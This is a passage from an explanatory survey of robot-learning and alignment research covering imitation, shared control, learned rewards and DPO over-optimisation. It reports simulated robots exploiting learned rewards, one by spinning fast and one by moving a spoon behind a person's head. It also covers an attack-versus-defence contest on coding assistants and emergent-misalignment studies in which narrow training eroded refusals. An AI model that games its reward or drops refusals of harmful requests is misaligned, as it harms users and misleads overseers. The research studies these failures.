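LILAC uses GPT-3, a language model, to classify each phrase by whether it depends on the objects in the scene. "To the left" doesn't, so LILAC can learn it from one example and use it anywhere. This helps explain why LILAC needed only 50 full demonstrations for five tasks, plus less than two hours of recorded corrections.

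Twelve university students each tried three of the tasks with LILAC and with two alternatives: a robot that imitated the demonstrations on its own, and joystick control without corrections. LILAC had the highest success rate at every stage. Its lead was statistically significant for grasping the object, moving it and finishing the task. The students also rated it significantly higher on six of seven survey questions.

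Some participants soon abandoned the learned controls and did most of the task through corrections, moving one axis at a time, so part of the benefit may have come from having ordinary manual control available. LILAC also interprets each phrase separately, so it can't process "undo that". The robot uses a correction as a sign of what the person wants at that moment, but doesn't infer a lasting reward function from it, as it would in inverse reinforcement learning.

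### Better data for imitation

Cui's group at UCLA took its first two doctoral students in September 2025 and three more a year later. The UCLA Robot Intelligence Lab lists three aims: better data for robot learning, robot foundation models that people can rely on, and autonomy that works well with the people around it. (A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, such as a language model.)

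Data quality matters because a robot that imitates people often learns their average action. Suppose that, in the same situation, one demonstrator moves the gripper 2 cm left and another moves it 2 cm right. The average is to stay still. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, split the expected squared error of a policy π into two parts:

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\|\pi(s) - \mu(s)\|^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_s\left[\mathrm{Var}(a \mid s)\right]$$

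Here μ(s) is the demonstrators' average action in situation s. Training can reduce the first part. The second part is the disagreement between demonstrators, which is 4 cm² in the gripper example, and only different data can reduce it.

Their method, RINSE, keeps the smoothest demonstrations, since skilled movements tend to be smooth. It scores smoothness in two ways. Spectral Arc Length (SAL) analyses the gripper's speed and penalises rapid jitter. Trajectory-Envelope Distance (TED) fits a smooth curve to the gripper's path and measures how far the real path strays from it. TED handles the moments around contact separately, so that grasping an object isn't counted as clumsiness.

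| Task | Demonstrations kept | Success with SAL | Success with TED | Success with all data | Success with random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport (simulated) | 50 of 300 | 55% | 46% | 39% | Not reported |
| Square (simulated) | 50 of 300 | 72% | 75% | 76% | Not reported |
| Tool Hang (simulated) | 100 of 200 | 71% | 58% | 63% | Not reported |
| Push Block (real robot) | 100 of 200 | 84% | 88% | 68% | 59% |
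| Pick and Place (real robot) | 40 of 80 | 68% | 76% | 76% | 55% |

Discarding most of the data often improved performance, and the results with random subsets show that the choice of demonstrations mattered. But neither score gave the best results on every task, and each did worse than the full data on some. The real-robot results come from 25 trials per policy, so the success rates of 88% and 68% represent 22 and 17 successes.

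Kulkarni and colleagues ran no user study, though the people who gave the real-robot demonstrations tended to move more smoothly in the ones they rated easier. Smoothness alone also isn't enough to judge a demonstration by, because a person can smoothly take an inefficient route, and some tasks, such as hammering, need abrupt movements. RINSE assumes that someone has already removed the failed demonstrations.

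D-REX, by Brown, Goo and Niekum, also ranked behaviour without asking people to rank it, but used the ranking to infer a reward. RINSE uses its ranking only to choose which demonstrations the robot copies. It concerns how well people demonstrate and doesn't infer what they want.

### A guarantee that a plan follows the rules

The lab's interest in guarantees is clearest in *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a system for robots that use a language model to plan. Such models write fluent plans that can't work, such as putting a plate into a closed dishwasher. Meta-Ctrl adjusts the model's choice of each *token*, a word or piece of a word, by multiplying the token's usual probability by an estimate of the probability that the finished plan will follow the rules. If no valid plan can follow from a token, the estimate is zero and the model can't choose that token.

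Tracking the plan's format and the state of the room together would take about 107 terabytes of memory for a typical task. Meta-Ctrl tracks the format token by token and the room action by action, which takes 1.6 gigabytes.

Meta-Ctrl provides a logical guarantee that every plan follows the rules its designers encoded, such as opening the dishwasher before loading it. This guarantee is certain, unlike Brown's bounds, which hold with a stated probability and limit how much reward a policy could lose. It is also narrower, because it doesn't cover whether the rules are complete, whether the arm will manage each step or whether the person wanted the task done.

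On 100 simulated household tasks, 1% of the plans a small language model produced alone ran to completion, and none achieved the whole goal. With Meta-Ctrl, every plan ran to completion, but only 47% achieved the goal. If the system proves that no plan can satisfy all the rules, it enforces only the format, and the guarantee about actions no longer applies.

### Help that people may not want

Cui's group also continues to work on inferring people's intentions. In *Intent at a Glance* (Tay, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a person wearing smart glasses looks at a plant and then at a tray, and a vision-language model (which handles images as well as text) infers that the robot should move the plant to the tray. The best model identified the intended task in 94% of 30 laboratory scenes, but only 73% of 45 scenes from more varied settings. Choosing a suitable grasp was harder, and the best result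 was 67%.

Six students compared this system, GAMMA, with a panel of on-screen buttons that let them steer the arm directly by gaze. GAMMA required less than half as much of their time and less mental effort. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, four of the six preferred the panel, mostly because it gave them more control. GAMMA's failed grasps probably contributed too, since users of the panel could correct mistakes as they happened.

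Four out of six is weak evidence about what most people prefer. If people had no preference on average, at least four of six would choose the panel about a third of the time. Small studies are better at detecting large differences than small ones, particularly when each person tries every method, as in the LILAC and GAMMA experiments. They can also reveal problems that a simulation would miss, such as people resenting a loss of control.

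These studies provide much less evidence about ordinary use. A laboratory session can't show how often a robot fails over a year, or whether people keep correcting it once the novelty wears off. The participants were also mostly students, while a gaze-controlled arm would be most useful to people who can't easily use their hands. Tay and colleagues had no participants with impairments. They cite earlier research in which people without substantial mobility impairments were especially likely to want control, so the intended users might well prefer GAMMA.

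DiSCo, a 2026 method by Brandon McMahan, Cui and others, lets a person share control with the machine. It uses a diffusion model, which produces a plan by gradually refining random noise. The user's recent actions guide that process, so the plan continues what the person was doing while staying close to expert demonstrations. Its designers can adjust the balance between following the expert, following the user and feeling responsive. The project page, *disco shared autonomy*, reports substantially better performance in simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, but gives no figures. The method probably works best when the user wants to do something the experts also did.

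### Losing skill when a machine helps

Shared control can also hide people's mistakes from them. A driver may take credit for steering that the computer corrected, and learn nothing. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, a collaboration between Cui's group, Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute, designed assistance that also helps people improve. It estimates how much a person could learn in situation s from the difference that help makes:

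$$\phi(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, \text{with help}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, \text{without help}]$$

Proximal State Nudging (PSN) steers people towards situations where help makes a large difference to R, the reward for the task, and gives less help there, while still aiming for good performance. On a straight road, a driver might score 9 with or without help, so the difference is 0 and there is little to learn. In a hopeless skid, the driver might score 1 either way, which also gives 0. Before a tight bend, the driver might score 8 with help and 4 without, a difference of 4.

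Thirty people in three equal groups drove on a simulated racetrack. Each drove two laps alone, then two practice laps, then two more alone. During practice, one group drove with PSN, one with ordinary shared control and one without help. Lap times improved about five times as much with PSN as with ordinary shared control. The PSN group also had less than half as many collisions during practice as the group without help.

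The group that practised without help improved its lap times significantly more than the PSN group, but the PSN group did better on smooth control and similarity to an expert's driving.

Another 30 people, again in three groups, learned parallel parking. PSN's advantage was clearest at starting angles that people hadn't practised, where the gain was more than seven times that from ordinary shared control. During practice, PSN users had fewer collisions than people without help, but people using ordinary shared control had the fewest.

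These results are encouraging evidence of learning within about an hour, but weak evidence about skill loss, because nobody tested the participants weeks later or studied experts who had relied on assistance for years. Srivastava and colleagues list longer studies of retention as a next step. The researchers also chose the goals, so PSN had to estimate only what people could do, not what they wanted.

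Much of the UCLA group's other recent work has moved further from inferring people's goals. The UCLA Robot Intelligence Lab's 2026 publications describe a wearable exoskeleton for recording hand movements, a system for controlling robot hands remotely and a large collection of simulated environments, which make it easier to gather demonstrations or train robots. The group also still works on inferring intentions, including in a 2025 paper on working out what someone controlling a robot remotely is trying to do.

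### Learning from where a demonstrator looks

Saran's doctoral research used gaze to infer which parts of a demonstration matter. Someone placing a spoon between two bowls may care only about its distance from the red one, and their gaze can reveal this. In 2019, Saran, Niekum and two colleagues found that adding gaze to Bayesian IRL improved reward inference and policy learning by up to 67% on a simple task. Gaze improved the division of a longer task into steps by at most 6%.

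In 2021, Saran and Niekum, with Ruohan Zhang and Elaine Schaertl Short, applied the idea to Atari games. A neural network that plays from images responds more strongly to some parts of the screen than to others. During training, they penalized the network for responding too weakly to places where the human player had looked. The gaze data are used only in training, so the finished program needs no eye tracker.

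They compared three imitation methods with and without the penalty, across 20 games. With the penalty, average performance rose by 95% for direct copying of actions, 343% for copying from observations without recorded actions and 390% for T-REX, the ranking method from Niekum's lab. Averages of percentage gains can mislead, because a game whose score rises from 10 to 100 counts as a 900% gain and can outweigh many small changes. Still, gaze helped all three methods, including T-REX, which infers a reward.

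Using gaze data depends on an accurate eye tracker, but trackers drift. People who type by gaze tend to compensate by looking slightly to one side of the key they want, which hides the error from the software. EyeO, published by Saran and colleagues in 2025, recalibrates the tracker while the person is reading and has no reason to compensate. In a study with 20 participants, this significantly improved typing efficiency. The team also interviewed six people connected with the ALS community, because ALS can leave people dependent on gaze to communicate. The interviews supported the need for automatic recalibration, but they don't show how well EyeO would work in daily use.

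At Microsoft Research, Saran continued to study what people want, but mostly outside robotics. In *interaction-grounded learning*, a machine acts, receives a signal and has to work out whether the signal means success. It is never given the reward, even during training, whereas EMPATHIC learned from events with known rewards. In 2022, Saran and colleagues extended this approach to signals that also contain information about the machine's own action, as can happen with a brain–computer interface. They proved guarantees for their method and tested it on existing datasets.

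A 2023 paper applied interaction-grounded learning to recommendations. The same response can mean satisfaction from one user and dislike from another, so the method learns different reward functions for different users. The paper tested the method in simulations and on records from a real service. Those records show how people behave in ordinary use but don't directly show whether they were satisfied.

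Saran's later work has moved towards the theory of RL. In a 2024 paper, Saran, Dipendra Misra and others studied when a machine can learn useful descriptions of the world from video alone. They proved that some methods work when the noise in the video is independent from frame to frame. But when the noise is correlated from frame to frame, as when people walk past in the background, learning from video can be exponentially worse than learning from data that include the actions taken.

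Saran now works in Sony AI's reinforcement learning group on imitation, interactive learning and *model-based* RL, in which a machine learns to predict the effects of its actions. Saran's stated goal is to make it easier for ordinary users to benefit from such systems, and Saran is still interested in provable guarantees. The guarantees in the video work concern how much data a machine needs to learn well, and don't limit how far its behaviour could depart from what a person wants.

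## Experiments on learned rewards and language models

A machine can predict people's judgements almost perfectly and still learn to do the wrong thing. Daniel Brown helped show how this happens in simulated robots, and Harshit Sikchi has studied a similar failure in language models. Prasoon Goyal has moved from working on rewards for game-playing programs to working on the safety of language models.

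### When an accurate reward trains bad behaviour

*Causal confusion* is relying on something that merely tends to accompany the real cause. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues, with Brown as last author, tested for it in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a jointed arm has to touch a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on their arm.

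A program with access to the true reward made the comparisons, so they contained no human error. The largest data set had 52,326 comparisons, one for every possible pair of 324 runs. The team fitted a reward function to the comparisons, checked it on new runs, and then used RL to train a policy on it.

| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward | Learned reward earned by first policy | Learned reward earned by second policy |
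|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that RL found policies that earned far more of the learned reward than competent policies did, so the problem was the learned reward and not the RL training.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. Joint speed was weakly correlated with higher reward in the training runs, so it received a small positive weight in the learned reward. For example, if each unit of speed adds 0.1 and speeds in the data reach 3, speed adds at most 0.3 and rarely changes which run scores higher. At a speed of 100, it adds 10 and outweighs everything else. The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. Nearly all the training runs had approached from the front, where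 moving further back also meant getting closer to the mouth.

RL agents can make a related mistake even when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always on the right, so agents could confuse running right with getting the coin.

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions to see what made the problem worse. In Reacher, irrelevant inputs hurt performance a lot, and it fell almost linearly as the team added more of them. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help much in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the distance to the mouth, which the robot needs.

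Missing inputs did more harm. In a version of the feeding task where the learned reward otherwise worked well, removing information about the food from the reward model's inputs cut success from 97% to 4%. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth, but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information, so the information mattered for learning the reward but hardly for doing the task.

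Policies also became much worse when a simulated judge mislabelled a small share of comparisons (under 3%), even though the reward models' accuracy on new comparisons stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Larger reward models didn't reliably help. In the itch task, neither more data nor a larger model was enough, but performance improved greatly once the team gave the reward model a direct signal that a scratch had happened.

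Tien and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, and neither worked. They penalised the policy for straying from the kind of behaviour in the training data, but RL produced policies that exploited the penalty as well. They also collected new comparisons from the latest policy over 50 rounds, but performance stayed poor. This is more discouraging than Brown's earlier result in Breakout, where one correctly ranked recording of each misjudged policy had fixed the learned reward. However, Tien and colleagues call their test of the second remedy preliminary, and a better choice of comparisons might work.

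The study is good evidence that high accuracy doesn't make a learned reward safe to optimise. It provides little evidence of how often such rewards fail, because the researchers chose tasks that showed the problem. In another task, making a simulated cheetah run, the larger data sets produced a roughly correct reward. The true reward there depended almost entirely on forward speed, which was a direct input to the reward model.

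### Learning a policy without a reward model

Sikchi worked with Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues on *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), a method that leaves out the separate reward. They start by questioning the usual assumption that people prefer whichever behaviour collects more reward. For example, a robot might earn 1 point for reaching a door and nothing otherwise. If it walks towards the door in one short clip and away from it in another, but doesn't reach it in either, both clips earn 0. The usual model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either clip, but most people would pick the first.

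Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) assumes that people choose the clip with less *regret*, meaning the reward lost by not acting as well as possible. For a single action, regret is the negative of the *advantage*:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

V\* is the highest total reward the robot can expect from situation s, and Q\* is the total it can expect if it takes action a first and acts perfectly afterwards. If V\* is 10 and Q\* is 7, the advantage (Q\* − V\*) is −3 and the regret is 3. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) uses the Bradley–Terry formula with each clip's total advantage in place of its total reward.

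The next step comes from *maximum-entropy* RL, which gives the robot a bonus for keeping its actions varied. A number α sets the size of the bonus. The best policy π\* then has a known relationship to the advantage:

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

So the better an action is, the more often the best policy takes it. Because of this, CPL can replace the unknown advantage with the log-probability of the policy it is training. Leaving out the discount for later steps, the probability that a person prefers clip σ⁺ to clip σ⁻ becomes

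$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \frac{\exp\left(\alpha \sum_{\sigma^+} \log \pi(a \mid s)\right)}{\exp\left(\alpha \sum_{\sigma^+} \log \pi(a \mid s)\right) + \exp\left(\alpha \sum_{\sigma^-} \log \pi(a \mid s)\right)}$$

Training adjusts the policy to make people's choices as probable as possible. Suppose α is 1 and each clip has two actions. The policy gives the actions in the first clip probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.30, and those in the second 0.2 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.10. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. If the person did choose it, training raises the probability of its actions relative to those in the other clip.

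The formula for Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) contains no reward function, and the method needs no RL. Because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1, CPL also avoids the problem that adding a constant to every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Hejna and colleagues proved that CPL finds the best policy if it has unlimited data and people choose according to regret.

The experiments compared CPL with P-IQL, which fits a reward first and then uses RL, on six simulated robot-arm tasks. With many comparisons per clip, CPL did better on most tasks. The two performed about equally when the policy worked from images and had few comparisons. CPL trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and used less than a quarter as many parameters.

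A program supplied those preferences, choosing by regret as CPL assumes. Hejna and colleagues argue that such labels should have helped P-IQL too. A smaller test used 100 or 500 human choices for each of four data sets from simulated walking and hopping robots. CPL's average score was higher than P-IQL's on three and much lower on the fourth (48 against 72). The choices in that fourth data set came from one person following rules planned in advance, so they may not reflect regret. The evidence for CPL from human choices is therefore thin, and its main advantage so far is simplicity.

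### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a widely used direct alignment algorithm that trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Hejna and colleagues showed that DPO is a special case of CPL in which each clip is one action long and both clips start from the same situation. In DPO, the prompt is the situation and the whole answer is the action.

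Developers had hoped that such methods might also avoid *over-optimisation*, where more training against a learned reward makes the real results worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had measured this for ordinary reward models, using a second, fixed reward model as a stand-in for people. Sikchi and Niekum helped test whether it also happens without a reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained language models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried each method with seven settings for how far the model could drift from its starting point, and used GPT-4 to judge how often the new summaries were better than those in the data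 set.

Quality rose and then fell as the models drifted further. With looser limits on drift, it often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. A formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the results well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here R is the gain in quality, a and b are constants fitted to the data, and d is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much the model's answers differ from those of the starting model. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, quality rises until d is about 2.7, then falls back to its starting level at about 7.4. A simple quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the results support the rise and fall in quality more strongly than this exact formula.

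The cause is that people's choices are consistent with too many different models. Suppose a model can give three answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. The votes suggest only that the first two are equally good. A model that gives each of them half the time satisfies DPO's objective, but so does one that almost always gives the third answer, which nobody has judged. Real data sets cover a tiny share of possible answers. Rafailov and colleagues adapted their proof of this from the CPL paper, which had identified the same problem for robots and suggested a correction that favours actions found in the data.

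The central warning from the causal confusion study also applied to DPO. DPO's implicit reward is higher for answers that training has made more likely. Rafailov and colleagues measured how often this reward was higher for the answer people preferred. Among models of the same size, that accuracy had no clear relationship with the quality of the summaries. Length played a similar role to the arm's speed in Reacher, and smaller models relied on it more. Correcting for length didn't stop the decline.

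Other findings transferred less well to language models. Larger language models over-optimised less, whereas Tien and colleagues found no reliable benefit from larger reward models. Limiting drift helped the language models at some settings, but penalising it made the simulated robots perform worse. That penalty relied on a separate network's estimate of drift, which RL could exploit, so the two results don't directly conflict.

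The summarisation results may not hold for much larger models, which the team lacked the computing power to test. GPT-4's judgments are also only a substitute for those of human readers. The results are unlikely to be due to a quirk of the Reddit posts, because tests with another model and another data set gave similar results.

### From a written request to behaviour

Much of Sikchi's other research is about RL and imitation in general. On a personal website, Sikchi describes Dual RL, published in 2024, as unifying the two through *duality*, which means restating an optimisation problem as a second, related problem. Dual RL led to new methods for imitation and for learning from existing data. In an earlier paper, Sikchi, Niekum, Akanksha Saran and Wonjoon Goo combined demonstrations and preferences in one framework. Sikchi does not describe any work done at OpenAI on the website.

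Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLZero*, let a person describe a task in words instead of writing a reward. Caleb Chuck, another of the lab's graduates, is also an author. The method has three steps:

1. A video model generates frames showing what the request might look like, such as a figure doing a cartwheel.
2. The system replaces each frame with the most similar real image from the robot's past experience.
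3. It selects a policy that should spend its time in situations like those in the matched images.

The third step is fast because most of the learning happens beforehand. The robot explores without a task and learns to summarise each situation s as a list of numbers, φ(s). It also learns a large family of policies, each labelled by a list z of the same length and nearly optimal for the reward φ(s)·z. To imitate the matched images, RLZero sets z to the average of φ(s) across them. If φ contained only height and speed, and the images averaged 0.9 and 0.8, z would be (0.9, 0.8), and the chosen policy would favour being upright and fast. The real features don't have such clear meanings. The method still uses the reward φ(s)·z, but nobody has to write it or train a new policy on it.

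RLZero took about 25 seconds to produce a policy for a new request, while its closest competitor, GenRL, needed three to five hours of training. GPT-4o compared each method's results with those of a simpler method on 25 tasks with simulated bodies, each run five times. RLZero won 104 of its 125 comparisons and GenRL won 96. That gap is small enough to be due to chance, so it is much clearer that RLZero is faster than that its results are better.

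Sikchi and colleagues argue that imitating a video is harder to exploit than maximising a score from a vision-language model. But the target was sometimes wrong, because the video model generated the wrong movement or because the image search matched the background or confused a figure's head with its legs. People can look at the frames to see what went wrong, which is much harder with a learned reward. All the tests were in simulation, so they don't show whether the method is safe or accurate enough for a physical robot.

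Goyal had used language differently, as a source of extra reward. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a program that earns a point only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything. In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) gave the program extra reward based on instructions such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left". They collected 6,870 descriptions of short clips of people playing and trained a network called LEARN to judge whether a set of actions matched a description.

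During play, the score φ is the network's probability that the actions so far match the instruction, minus its probability that they don't. The extra reward depends on how that score changes:

$$R_{\text{lang}} = \gamma\,\phi_t - \phi_{t-1}$$

With the discount γ close to 1, a rise in φ from 0.2 to 0.6 adds about 0.4 to the reward and a fall back to 0.2 subtracts about 0.4, so the program gains nothing by going back and forth. Goyal and colleagues proved that the extra reward doesn't change which policy is best. A misread instruction can therefore slow learning, but unlike the learned rewards in Reacher, it can't make the wrong goal optimal.

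Across 15 tasks, the paper reports that the program completed the task 60% more often on average with the language reward than without it, for the same amount of play, but its reported averages of 1,529 and 903 completions give 69%. Learning was significantly faster in 11 tasks and slower in one. LEARN used only how often the program took each action, not what was on the screen, which probably worked because most objects in the game can be used in only one way. *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Ramachandra and Yu, 2023) later extended LEARN, and its program completed tasks more often on a set of 15 from the same game.

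### Refusals and misalignment in language models

At Amazon, Goyal has worked on the safety of language models. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to make AI coding assistants safer. Five university teams built assistants, and five built programs to attack them. The contest ran again in 2026, according to Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge*. Goyal is second of the paper's 16 authors, and the paper credits Amazon's team as a whole with building the baseline coding model, the tournament system and the evaluation tools.

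Goyal also co-wrote *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025). Its title page gives Goyal's affiliation as Amazon AGI, which supports The Org's listing of Goyal as an Amazon scientist. The paper is about adjusting which requests a model refuses. For example, a medical chatbot has to give medical advice that a general chatbot might decline to give. Mushtaq and colleagues found that removing refusals on one narrow subject could also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests on unrelated subjects. They saw this effect in two open models of about 7 billion parameters, and how far it spread depended on the subject.

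Training that also included examples of appropriate refusals on the other subjects repaired much of the damage, with some subjects recovering fully and others only partly. The effect seemed to spread more between subjects the model represented similarly. The experiments adjusted only two subjects, so this is a promising lead but not a reliable way to predict side effects.

*Emergent misalignment* usually means that training a model on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes it give malicious answers on other subjects. Mushtaq and colleagues measured refusals, and a model can refuse less often without becoming malicious. Their result is better evidence of links between safety training on different subjects than of the models acquiring bad aims.

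Rewards can cause the broader effect too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers in a narrow area made reasoning models misaligned in many others. The rewards in that study were wrong on purpose, whereas those in Tien and colleagues' simulations were wrong by accident. An accidental error might have the same effect in a language model, but these experiments didn't test that. Broad misalignment is less likely in a robot policy that has learned only to move a spoon, since it has few other behaviours to corrupt.
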